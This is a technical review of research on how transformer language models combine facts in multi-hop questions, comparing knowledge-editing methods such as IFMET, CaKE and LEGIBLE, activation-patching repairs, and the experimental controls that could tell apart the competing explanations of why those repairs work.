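In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, a different team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for the second copy in GPT-J 6B. For two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the logit lens at the last position showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Erasing the bridge entity in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less likely, but the same erasure had almost no effect on single-hop questions.

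They also argue that deep MLP layers retrieve the second fact, but their test of this is weak. They changed an MLP layer's output to lower the score of the bridge entity, such as "Spain", then measured the probability of the answer, such as "Madrid", from the same altered output. No computation happens between the change and the measurement, so the answer's probability may have dropped simply because "Spain" and "Madrid" have similar output vectors.

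Their editing results are more convincing. PMET, an editing method in the same family as ROME, changes the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. After the edit, the model correctly answered 64.3% of two-hop questions when the edited fact was the first hop and 2.9% when it was the second. Before the edit, it correctly answered 50.6% and 41.7% of the corresponding questions using the original facts, so the second kind of question was not much harder to begin with.

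Shi found the same pattern in newer models with AlphaEdit, which also changes early MLP layers. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B answered 30 to 58% of questions when only the first hop was new, but only 6 to 12% when only the second hop was new.

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, makes two edits. The first is an ordinary PMET edit with the prompt "The capital city of Spain is", applied to layers 3 to 8 at the subject's last token. The second uses a two-hop prompt whose second hop is the same fact, such as the question about Barcelona, and changes layers 16 to 20 at the last position. Both edits rewrite an MLP matrix with a formula similar to CREME's, though CREME repairs the use of old facts instead of adding new ones.

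On the 3,000 questions of MQuAKE-3K, which have two to four hops, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET. Where the edited facts came at the end of the chain, it rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. On a subset of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Edit | Multi-hop questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
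| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deep edit only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Both edits, but a single-hop prompt for the deep one | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Both edits, but both in shallow layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |

The last row supports the claim about layers, since the two-hop prompt did not help when only the shallow layers were edited. The row above it shows that editing deep layers isn't enough on its own. The key for that edit must also come from a prompt in which the model works out "Spain" itself, so the form in which the subject reaches those layers matters too.

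The second edit also trains the model to answer a two-hop question with "Hartford", so IFMET helps most where the new fact supplies the final answer. We can't tell from this whether a model can use "Hartford" as a bridge entity.

### Training a fact in several roles

Yao and colleagues argue that editing early layers fails when the new fact is the second hop, and editing late layers fails when it is the first. Their editing method, CaKE, therefore trains all layers instead of hand-picked ones. It uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights frozen. The training examples use the new fact in different positions.

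Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. Some training examples restate this in different words. In others, three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the question is what citizenship the person in green has, so the model has to identify the person before it can use the fact. In a third kind, Japan is on page 6 of a book and China is on page 72, and the question is which page the person's country appears on. Here the model has to use the fact first and then use "Japan" to find the page. The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary so that the examples don't reveal test answers.

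The table shows results on MQuAKE-CF-3k. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy on the separate hops and the second is the accuracy on the whole question. "LoRA" means training on the plain facts alone. Yao and colleagues used their own version of IFMET. Of the methods shown, they ran only LoRA and CaKE on the largest model.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
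| LoRA | 66.0 / 27.6% | 35.1 / 24.9% | 93.1 / 53.2% |
| ROME | 86.8 / 17.6% | 75.4 / 10.7% | |
| MEMIT (ROME over several layers) | 76.3 / 11.5% | 82.6 / 11.1% | |
| IFMET | 81.9 / 23.2% | 83.7 / 25.7% | |
| CaKE | 90.6 / 57.3% | 90.6 / 61.4% | 93.5 / 65.4% |

Some of CaKE's large lead over plain LoRA has nothing to do with composition. In Qwen2.5 7B, plain LoRA got only 35% of the separate hops right, so the model had few correct facts to combine. The 70-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison because both methods taught it the facts equally well, and there CaKE leads by 12 points.

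Shi retested CaKE and separated two kinds of question that the benchmark mixes. In the first kind, the answer is the word that the edit introduced. This describes 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and plain fine-tuning gets 81 to 89% of such questions right. The second kind uses the new fact as the first hop and asks for something the model already knew about the new bridge entity, as in the question about gelato. On 213 questions of this kind, CaKE scored 27 to 34% in three models, and plain fine-tuning scored 30% in all three.

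AlphaEdit, which edits early layers, does badly when the new fact is the second hop, while fine-tuning does badly when it is the first.

Fine-tuning's good results on second hops may also come partly from models giving the new answer too widely. After fine-tuning, the three models retained only 26 to 42% of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. If a model answers "Hartford" to many questions about capitals, it will also get the question about Barcelona right without working out that Barcelona is in Spain.

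### The bridge entity as an output and as an input

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had suspected. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, with no two-hop examples. The models learned the facts but could not infer $c$ from $a$.

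To see why, Lin and colleagues replaced $b$ in a second-hop question with the hidden state the model had computed for the first hop, which should represent $b$. The model could not produce $c$. It had learned $b$ as an output and as an input, but nothing in its training had taught it to treat the two as the same thing.

Their remedy, which they call the identity bridge, is to add training examples in which the input and the correct output are both $b$. With only one kind of first-hop relation, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions from zero to nearly 100% in Llama-, Qwen3- and Gemma-style models. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of first-hop relations to nine.

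Surprisingly, the repaired models may not be doing two hops. Lin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model that is too simple to do them. It gives each input token a row of scores for the possible outputs, and adds up the rows:

$$f(a, r_1, r_2) = W_a + W_{r_1} + W_{r_2}$$

This model never computes $b$ on the way, so it can answer correctly only if the row for $a$ already favours $c$.

A small example shows how the identity bridge can cause this. Suppose there are two chains, $a_1 \to b_1 \to c_1$ and $a_2 \to b_2 \to c_2$, with the relations ignored, and each row lists the scores for $b_1, b_2, c_1, c_2$. With the identity bridge, the row for $b_1$ needs high scores for both $b_1$ and $c_1$, so it might be $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. The row for $a_1$ only needs a high score for $b_1$, so it could be either $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ or a copy of the row for $b_1$.

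Gradient descent tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is often smaller when rows share a pattern. For the four rows together, it is 4 if the $a$ rows copy the $b$ rows and about 4.47 if they don't. Training therefore favours the copy, which links $a_1$ to $c_1$ although no example connected them. Without the identity bridge, the row for $b_1$ can be $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The norm is then 4 with or without copying, so training doesn't favour the link.

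Lin and colleagues saw signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on single facts, these models gave a higher probability to an author's birthplace when a prompt asked which city the novel "was born" in, without mentioning an author. Biran and colleagues would have discarded such a question because the model can answer it without the first relation. In the small transformers, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights brought the state for the first hop closer to that of $b$ itself, which looks more like real composition.

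How much the identity bridge matters seems to depend on the setting. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that two-hop reasoning fails without the bridge in one simplified model, where the learned representations of $a$ and $b$ then stay nearly orthogonal. But *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained a GPT-2-like model with identity examples on a task with more relations for both hops, and two-hop accuracy stayed at zero.

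The two-hop curse suggests that learning to copy a name is not enough. Llama 3 8B can surely repeat the word "Hay", but it still could not combine the facts about Russ and Hay. It lacked a link between "Russ's spouse" and the state from which it looks up facts about Hay.

### Writing the entity into the first hop

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains this link directly. Suppose again that the new fact makes someone a citizen of Japan. Before training, the original model reads "This is about Japan", and Shi records the hidden state at "Japan" after a chosen layer $t$. During training, the model also processes descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of" that person. A penalty pulls the state at the end of the description, after the same layer, towards the recorded one:

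$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(\text{description}) - e_t(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the state in the model under training and $e_t$ is the recorded state. A second penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, has the same form but holds the descriptions of three other people's countries where they were. The full loss adds both to the ordinary loss for predicting the sentences that state the fact:

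$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 3\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

The training uses no two-hop questions. The model itself generates the descriptions from a template for the relation.

Shi chose $t$ by blocking attention to the end of the first hop from a given layer onwards, and finding the earliest such layer at which the original model still gave at least 90% of its correct two-hop answers. By that layer, the second hop has mostly finished using the bridge entity. The chosen $t$ was layer 24 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 32 for Llama-3-8B and 26 of 36 for Qwen3-8B.

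Although the second hop starts well before these layers, the penalty also changes the weights of lower layers, so the state already moves towards "Japan" from about layer 8 in Qwen2.5-7B. When Shi applied the penalty where the second hop starts to use the bridge entity (layer 10 in Qwen2.5-7B), the state drifted away again by layer 24. Accuracy across the three models was then 57 to 59%, compared with 62 to 71% when the penalty was applied at the later layers.

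The next table covers the 213 questions in which the new fact is the first hop. The first row gives the accuracy of the unedited models on the same chains with their original facts. The last column shows how many of the model's correct answers about other subjects with the same relation stayed correct after the edit.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
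| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 26–42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 25–39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 93–99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 46–66% |

Models edited with LEGIBLE combine the new facts more often than unedited models combine the facts they originally learned. The scoring is generous because it accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output and in either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects outputs naming the bridge entity or the old answer, the edited models scored 45 to 53% and the unedited models 30 to 37%.

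The hidden states support Shi's explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi checked whether the state at the end of the first hop, taken after layer 24, resembled the new entity or the old one more. Before the edit, it resembled the new entity more in 23% of the questions. Fine-tuning raised this to only 38% and CaKE to 37%, while LEGIBLE raised it to 100%. The state also affects the model's answers. When Shi put the old entity's state back into models trained with a version of LEGIBLE, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%.

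The result is therefore mainly about the format in which the new fact is written. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" but leaves the state at the end of the first hop largely unchanged, and the second hop depends on that state. The right state has to be at that position, where later positions read it, and in a layer where it will last until the second hop has used it.

However, LEGIBLE also made the models lose between a third and a half of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. That is better than ordinary fine-tuning but far worse than AlphaEdit, which almost matched the unedited models on these questions and changed almost nothing else. Someone who wants to change one fact safely may prefer AlphaEdit, unless the fact is needed as a second hop.

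LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% with fine-tuning to 49% on the version of the two-hop curse in which the second fact is real. The model answered 67% of questions correctly when they named the bridge entity. Shi did not try the harder version, in which both facts are invented. LEGIBLE would probably help less there, because the original model has no useful representation of Hay as a person for the training to copy.

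Shi also used LEGIBLE on facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, which changes only how the model stores the first fact. On two-hop questions with second relations that the training had not touched, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model knew both hops of every question, so its 50 original errors were composition failures, and LEGIBLE repaired 37 of them. The repair has to be made fact by fact. When Shi rewrote 120 facts about one relation, accuracy on its other facts hardly changed, going from 54% to 56%.

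## Whether a repair works because of what is patched in

When back-patching changes a wrong answer about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono", the natural explanation is that the patch brought a representation of Lennon to the layers that store facts about him while the model could still use those facts. But the patch also sends a hidden state through extra layers, and the added computation might help regardless of what was missing. The patch might also just shift the model into a state in which it answers, without carrying any information about Lennon.

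The explanations make different predictions. If timing matters, patching in a different musician should make the model name that musician's spouse. If computation matters, the same patch should also help with questions where no entity arrives late. If the patch only puts the model into an answering state, a patch from an unrelated question should work about as well as the right one.

Biran and colleagues describe their results in ways that fit more than one explanation. They write that rerunning parts of the computation is often enough to extract the answer, which suggests that computation explains the repair. But they also write that back-patching gives the model time to resolve the second hop. Most of the experiments that distinguish between these explanations come from related tasks.

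### When the first hop is an image

Many models that process images consist of an image encoder, a pretrained text model, and an adapter that turns the encoder's output into vectors the text model can process like tokens. If such a model is given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, the first hop is recognising the glacier and the second is recalling that it is in Argentina.

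Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 image-reading models on questions of this kind. They discarded a question if the model could not name the entity in the picture, much as the two-hop studies discard questions whose first hop fails. They then asked the same question in text, naming the entity. They usually put this version to the text model that the image-reading model was built on. Eleven of the 14 did worse with images. The table shows six of them, with and without written reasoning.

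| Model | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

To find the missing step, they estimated how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to correct answers. The text models relied on early layers at the entity's name and on middle to late layers at the last position. When answering from images, the three LLaVA models relied only on the middle to late layers at the last position. Gemma and Qwen, which lost little or no accuracy, relied on both sets of layers.

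Venhoff and colleagues then tried to restore the early step. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it had answered incorrectly but its text model had answered correctly. They recorded the outputs of the text model's early MLP layers at the entity's name and copied them into the same layers of the LLaVA model. With the best range of layers for each model, this recovered 35% of the lost answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching the image tokens recovered 13%. Extending the range of layers in the main experiment recovered fewer answers, which they take as evidence that the early layers matter most.

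The result supports the timing explanation, but the comparison with random positions is not quite fair. Venhoff and colleagues chose each position with a score that favours the text model's answer, which was always correct on these questions. The correct answer therefore partly guided the choice of position, which may explain some of the difference between 35% and 16%.

It is also unclear what the copied outputs contain. Text models seem to retrieve facts about an entity in their early MLP layers, so the outputs at "Perito Moreno Glacier" may already include Argentina. In that case, the patch supplies the result of the second hop rather than an entity the model can use to start it. The experiment shows that the LLaVA models lack this early retrieval, but not why. Copying the outputs for another glacier would have shown whether the answer changes with the entity.

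The evidence that the entity arrives late comes from a separate test, in which Venhoff and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the object in a picture from the hidden states at each layer. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle to late layers, whereas in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. The classifiers read the states at the question's tokens, not the image's, so the early layers of the LLaVA models may have lacked the object at those positions either because the models recognised it late or because they passed it on late.

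Back-patching's poor result is weak evidence against it, because the layers may have been badly chosen. In the two smaller LLaVA models, the states came from layers 6 to 16, which may be too early to represent the entity well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they went into layers 13 to 23, which may be too late for the early MLP layers to use them.

Written reasoning usually helped more with images than with text. Pixtral-12B gained 12 points with images and 4 with text, which closed the gap between the two. The timing explanation predicts this, but written reasoning also adds computation, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

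### The same patch on text prompts

*Same Task, Different Circuits* includes a control for computation. The paper tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each in image and text form: counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the colour of an object by its position, recalling facts and judging the mood of a scene. It found that the hidden states of image tokens come to resemble those of matching text only in later layers, after other positions have already used them. Back-patching makes the text-like states available earlier.

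They copied the states of all image tokens at once, in windows of one, three or five layers, and reported the best setting for each model and task. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

The control applied the same patch to the text prompts. Text tokens are already in the right form, so any gain from patching them should come from the extra computation. The control gained less than the image patch in about 79% of cases, which suggests that the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

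However, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B already answered 99% of the arithmetic problems correctly in text form, compared with 68% and 88% in image form, so even a patch that adds useful computation could hardly raise the text scores. This cannot explain the whole difference, because other text tasks left more room for improvement.

Factual recall is the task closest to a two-hop question, and the control did unexpectedly well on it. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the control beat the image patch for more than half of the layer choices. Even with the best layers, the image patch gained only 0.3 points of a 5.4-point gap between text and images in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 1.8 points of a 14.2-point gap in Gemma-3-12B. In Pixtral-12B, it gained 2.4 points of a 38.4-point gap. For two of the three models, then, this experiment gives no sign that bringing a recognised entity forward helps recall more than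 extra computation does. The gains are also too small to show much benefit from computation.

The researchers also repeated the patch up to ten times. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, whereas further rounds should have helped if more computation were enough. They suggest that repetition moves the states further from anything the layers encountered in training. Repetition therefore adds computation but also damages the state, so the test can't separate the two effects.

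### States from other facts

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) varied the content of the patch directly, though they tested single facts rather than two-hop questions. They taught Pythia-410M, a small model, the capitals of invented countries in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right capital after "- Capital of X:".

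They repaired the second prompt by replacing the hidden state at its last position with one from a prompt that ends in "is". The next table shows how often the model then gave the correct capital for each source of the state and each layer. Each state goes into the same layer it came from. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer, so a patch there replaces the colon with the word "is".

| Source of the state | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
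|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same country's capital | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Another country's capital | 94.8% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| A currency question | 94.8% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| A population question | 94.8% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 89.5% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of equal size | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Patching in a hidden state from another country worked almost as well as patching in the right one. This is possible because the right country's name is still in the prompt, and later layers can collect information from it. The patched state seems mainly to signal to those layers that an answer should come next. Patching at the position of the country's name instead had no effect at any layer.

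Patching in the state from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, worked well in the first few layers but hardly at all by layer 6. At deeper layers, the patched state therefore has to come from a question about some entity, though it doesn't have to be the right entity. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline, from 72% at layer 4 to 14% at layer 6. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 60% of the prompts without any patch, even the weather sentence restored about 99% at every layer tested.

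Much of the effect comes from one direction in the hidden state. Jang and colleagues computed the difference between the hidden states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", two prompts that don't mention capitals. Adding this vector to the failing prompt's hidden state raised accuracy in Pythia-410M from 0 to 92.1%. When they removed the same direction from a vector that had repaired the prompt, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

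Studies that use only random vectors as a control can show that a repair requires a meaningful state, but not that it requires the right one. If Jang and colleagues had made only that comparison, they would have found 96% for the right state against 0% for random vectors, and might have concluded that the state carried the fact.

How far this applies to two-hop repairs is uncertain. Biran and colleagues ended both their single-hop and two-hop prompts in "is", so mishandled colons cannot explain the failures they found. A two-hop question could still leave the model in a state less suited to answering than a simple question does. Back-patching at the last position might then help by restoring a more suitable state, since "Imagine" remains in the prompt throughout.

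The repair by Ghandeharioun and colleagues is less open to this objection. They patched a description of Microsoft into "The current CEO of", a prompt that names no company. An answering state alone could make the model name a chief executive, but it would not favor Microsoft's over any other.

### Patches from written reasoning

The same question arises when researchers move hidden states between longer solutions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark twice, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the final number. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning to the end of the second prompt, in the same layer.

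LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. At least one patch led to the correct answer in 99.5% of problems for LLaMA and 99.7% for Qwen, including nearly all those where the written reasoning had gone wrong. One of these problems asks for the profit on a house bought for $80,000, with $50,000 of repairs that raise its value by 150%. LLaMA's written solution gave $120,000, but after a patch from the word "increases" the model reached the correct answer, $70,000.

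These near-perfect rates rely on oracle selection over every token and about half the layers. The average success rate of individual patches is more informative. It ranged from 20% to 31% in LLaMA and from 25% to 34% in Qwen, depending on whether the patch went into early, middle or late layers. These rates are well above the direct-answer baseline for LLaMA, but only somewhat above it for Qwen.

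As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a random vector of the same size. Only 20.7% still gave the correct answer. They conclude that the content of the state matters, but as the experiment on capitals shows, we cannot tell from this result which content matters. They did not report any test that patched in a state from a different problem.

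LLaMA's outputs after patching suggest that many patches worked by getting it to reason in writing. Its answers were correct 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final number, as the prompt requested, which is barely more than without a patch. So if the patched state contained the solution, the model could rarely state it directly.

The position of the best patches supports the same conclusion. With enough room to write, the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the reasoning solved up to 80% of the problems, close to LLaMA's 84.6% with ordinary written reasoning. No single combination from the later quarters solved more than 24%. If the states mainly carried results, those from later tokens should work better, because by then the model has calculated more. An early state may instead carry a plan,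 or just a tendency to start explaining. Patching in a state from another problem could distinguish between these, because it might carry the tendency but not the plan.

Patches into reasoning that is already under way have been much less successful. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They took hidden states from a correct solution and mixed them into a new one:

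$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the state from the correct solution replaces the other completely.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Mixture with $\alpha = 0.3$ | 52% | 20% |
| Mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0% | 7% |
| Subtracting an "error direction" | 61–65% | 47% |

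No transfer from a correct solution improved accuracy. The intervention in the last row instead removes a direction that a linear classifier had associated with wrong solutions, and it helped only the larger model. The percentages are consistent with 23 problems for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, so the larger model's rise from 33% to 47% may amount to two problems.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that hidden states can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. Their results show only that transferring states from a correct solution in this way did not correct the errors. The correct states may contain useful information that the transfer destroys. Two solutions to the same problem usually contain different text, so a state from one may not fit the words around it in the other. Mixing the original and correct states equally did even worse than full replacement, perhaps because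 it produces a state the model would never reach on its own.

The two studies are compatible. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched a model that had been told not to show its work, so a push towards written reasoning could help a great deal. The models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were already reasoning in writing, so such a push could not help them. This fits the answering-state explanation, although the studies also differ in their problems and in how they count success.

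### Controls for a two-hop repair

A study of two-hop repairs could test the three explanations with a few additional runs. The most informative run would patch in the wrong bridge entity. For the question about "Imagine", the patch could come from "The spouse of the performer of Born in the U.S.A. is", taken at the same position and layer. If the model now answers "Patti Scialfa", Bruce Springsteen's wife, the content of the patch determines the answer. If it still answers "Yoko Ono", Lennon's identity did not have to come from the patch. The test is clearer at the end of the first hop, because the patched state at the last position may already contain "Patti Scialfa" as the answer. The content of Shi's inserted states mattered in a version of this test, where the wrong entity did much worse than the right one.

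Patching in a random vector of equal size measures how often disturbance alone repairs an answer, much like the random words in the memory injection experiments. The random vector should replace every patch, including those that failed. Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced only successful patches to avoid counting chance repairs, but a baseline for back-patching needs to measure how often those occur.

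A patch from an unrelated prompt, such as "The capital of France is", tests whether the repair comes from putting the model in an answering state. The patched state contains neither Lennon nor Ono, but it comes from a point where the model is about to answer a question. If this patch repairs nearly as many failures as the real one, the repair is weak evidence about the role of the bridge entity. The weather sentence shows that the choice of prompt matters, so several prompts would be better than one, some with an entity and some without.

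Researchers should also **choose the layers in advance**, using one set of questions, and test them on another. Jang and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the vector they added to failing prompts on 300 facts, then tested it on a different 300. If a study searches for the best layers on each question, it should run the same search for every control.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether their patch harmed questions that needed no repair. Their questions have an unstated requirement. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to have the car there. They took a hidden state from a version that states the requirement and patched it into the original question and into a paired question where the requirement does not apply. They chose the layer by how well a classifier could read the requirement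 there, rather than by whether patching there worked.

In Qwen3-14B, the patch multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting wrong one by about 590 in the original questions. In the paired questions, it reduced those odds by a factor of about 2.3, so it did not simply push the model towards the same answer everywhere. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure had almost no effect, even though the classifier identified the requirement with 88% accuracy. A two-hop study could pair each question with a single-hop question about the same bridge entity, and report how many correct single-hop answers the patch turns wrong.

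## What the repairs show about which layers do which hop

Researchers tested the repairs on models with 12 to 80 layers, so a layer number means little without the model's depth. The table gives both for the layers where each method worked best. The shares of depth are approximate, partly because some software numbers layers from 0 and some from 1.

| Method | Model (layers) | Best layers | Share of depth |
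|---|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | GPT2-Small (12) | 6 and 7 | 50 and 58% |
| | GPT2-Large (36) | 8 and 14 | 22 and 39% |
| | LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 3 | 9% |
| | OpenAlpaca-3B (26) | 26 | 100% |
| CREME, last position | LLaMA-2-7B (32) | 18 and 19 | 56 to 59% |
| Patchscopes repair | Vicuna 13B (40) | into 6–16 | into 15–40% |
| Back-patching, end of first hop | LLaMA 2 13B (40) | from low layers, never into high ones | heat-map only |
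| Back-patching, last position | LLaMA 2 13B (40) | from upper layers into low ones | heat-map only |
| Auto-Patch, main test | LLaMA 2 7B (32) | from 15 into 8 | from 47% into 25% |
| Auto-Patch, smaller test | LLaMA 2 7B (32) | from 10–12 into 5–7 | from 31–38% into 16–22% |
| Back attention | Llama 7B (32) | into 6 | into 19% |

Methods that insert a hidden state into another layer generally work best when the state enters in the first 40% of the network. Shi's recorded states of a named entity fit this pattern, since they worked in layers 2 to 10 of a 28-layer model.

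Some of this agreement comes from the design of the methods, because Back-patching and Auto-Patch only move states to earlier layers. Moving a state from the later to the earlier of two randomly chosen layers would, on average, put the target about a third of the way up. The Patchscopes repair is better evidence, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination of layers and late targets still failed. But an early target also leaves more layers to run afterwards, which would help under almost any theory.

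Jan and colleagues also varied the distance between the two layers. They started by moving states from layer 16 to layer 14, then raised the source and lowered the target by one layer at a time. Accuracy first rose and then fell slightly, perhaps because states from distant layers are less compatible. Both layers changed at every step, so we can't tell from this test which of them mattered.

CREME acts later, just past the middle of the network, but it edits the attention output at the last position. This is compatible with the early targets if the model identifies the bridge entity in early layers and attention collects the result in later ones.

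Memory injection fits no such pattern. Its best layer ranges from near the bottom in LLaMA-2-7B to the very top in OpenAlpaca-3B. Even within GPT2-Large, the best layer was 14 on the handwritten prompts and 8 on the generated ones. This is probably because the injected vector can either directly make associated words more likely or start a second hop, and the best layer may depend on which effect is stronger in a given model.

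### The hop-by-hop account at its strongest

LLaMA 2 7B provides the strongest evidence for the account because two groups studied it with different tools. Biran and colleagues found that, in questions the model answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the first hop at layer 8.9 on average. The first sign of information reaching the last position came at layer 12.8, and the answer became readable there at layer 16.2. At about layer 25, the attention and MLP outputs first favoured the word that the model went on to produce.

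Li and colleagues made correct answers less likely in the same model by erasing the bridge entity at layers 15 to 20. Together, the two studies suggest that the lower layers resolve "the performer of Imagine" to Lennon at the position of "Imagine", attention in the middle layers carries that result or something computed from it to the last position, and the layers above retrieve his wife. This sequence would explain why a repair should deliver the bridge entity early, and why facts written only into early layers work as first hops but rarely as second hops.

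At the last position, however, the answer became readable before the bridge entity did in three of the six models, by as much as 4.5 layers in LLaMA 3 70B. This is consistent with the account, because the bridge entity was readable at "Imagine" earlier still. Attention might move facts about Lennon from there to the last position without ever bringing a readable "Lennon" with them.

CREME edits layers 18 and 19, which come slightly after the layer where the answer becomes readable at the last position. This strengthens the suspicion that its edit supplies part of the answer itself.

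Biran and colleagues describe the sequence as one prominent pathway and think others most likely exist. They also expect longer questions to work similarly, but tested only two-hop questions.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues tested longer questions. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the home country of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", which leads through Lennon, Ono and Japan to Tokyo. They selected two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE for which a model correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer where each entity was readable, both at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and at the last position.

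If the model works hop by hop, Lennon should become readable at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than Tokyo does at the last position. The table shows the average first layer at which each entity is readable in Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer became readable first, counting only questions where both entities were readable.

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last position | Answer came first |
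|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% of 116 |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It appears in the averages only for the four-hop questions, but the last column shows that it also occurs in a sizeable minority of two-hop questions. At the last position of the four-hop questions, the entities became readable in reverse order. In terms of the example, Tokyo came first, followed by Japan at layer 6.1, Ono at 13.2 and Lennon at 19.4.

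The pattern is weaker in GPT-J. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.37 on average and the answer only at layer 9.47, but these averages come from at most 42 questions.

Accidental readings could produce such an inversion, because one chance success is enough to set the first layer at which a name counts as readable. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer model had a 20% chance of producing the answer's name by accident and a 15% chance of producing the bridge entity's. On average, the answer would first appear at about layer 5 and the bridge entity at about layer 6.5, a gap as large as the one in the four-hop questions. With nearly a hundred attempts per hidden state, a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt would produce chances of this size.

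Accidental readings could explain the difference between short and long questions only if answers to long questions were easier to hit by chance, perhaps because more of them are large countries or other common names. When Liu and colleagues applied their 90% filter for accidental readings to the whole dataset, the four-hop averages moved to 5.93 for the bridge entity and 5.76 for the answer, so the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the filter to each question separately, the gap shrank to 0.8. Even the filtered gap may be too large, because a lucky guess about a country can still resemble a question about a country. A better control would count how often the readings for one question contain the answer to a different question of the same type.

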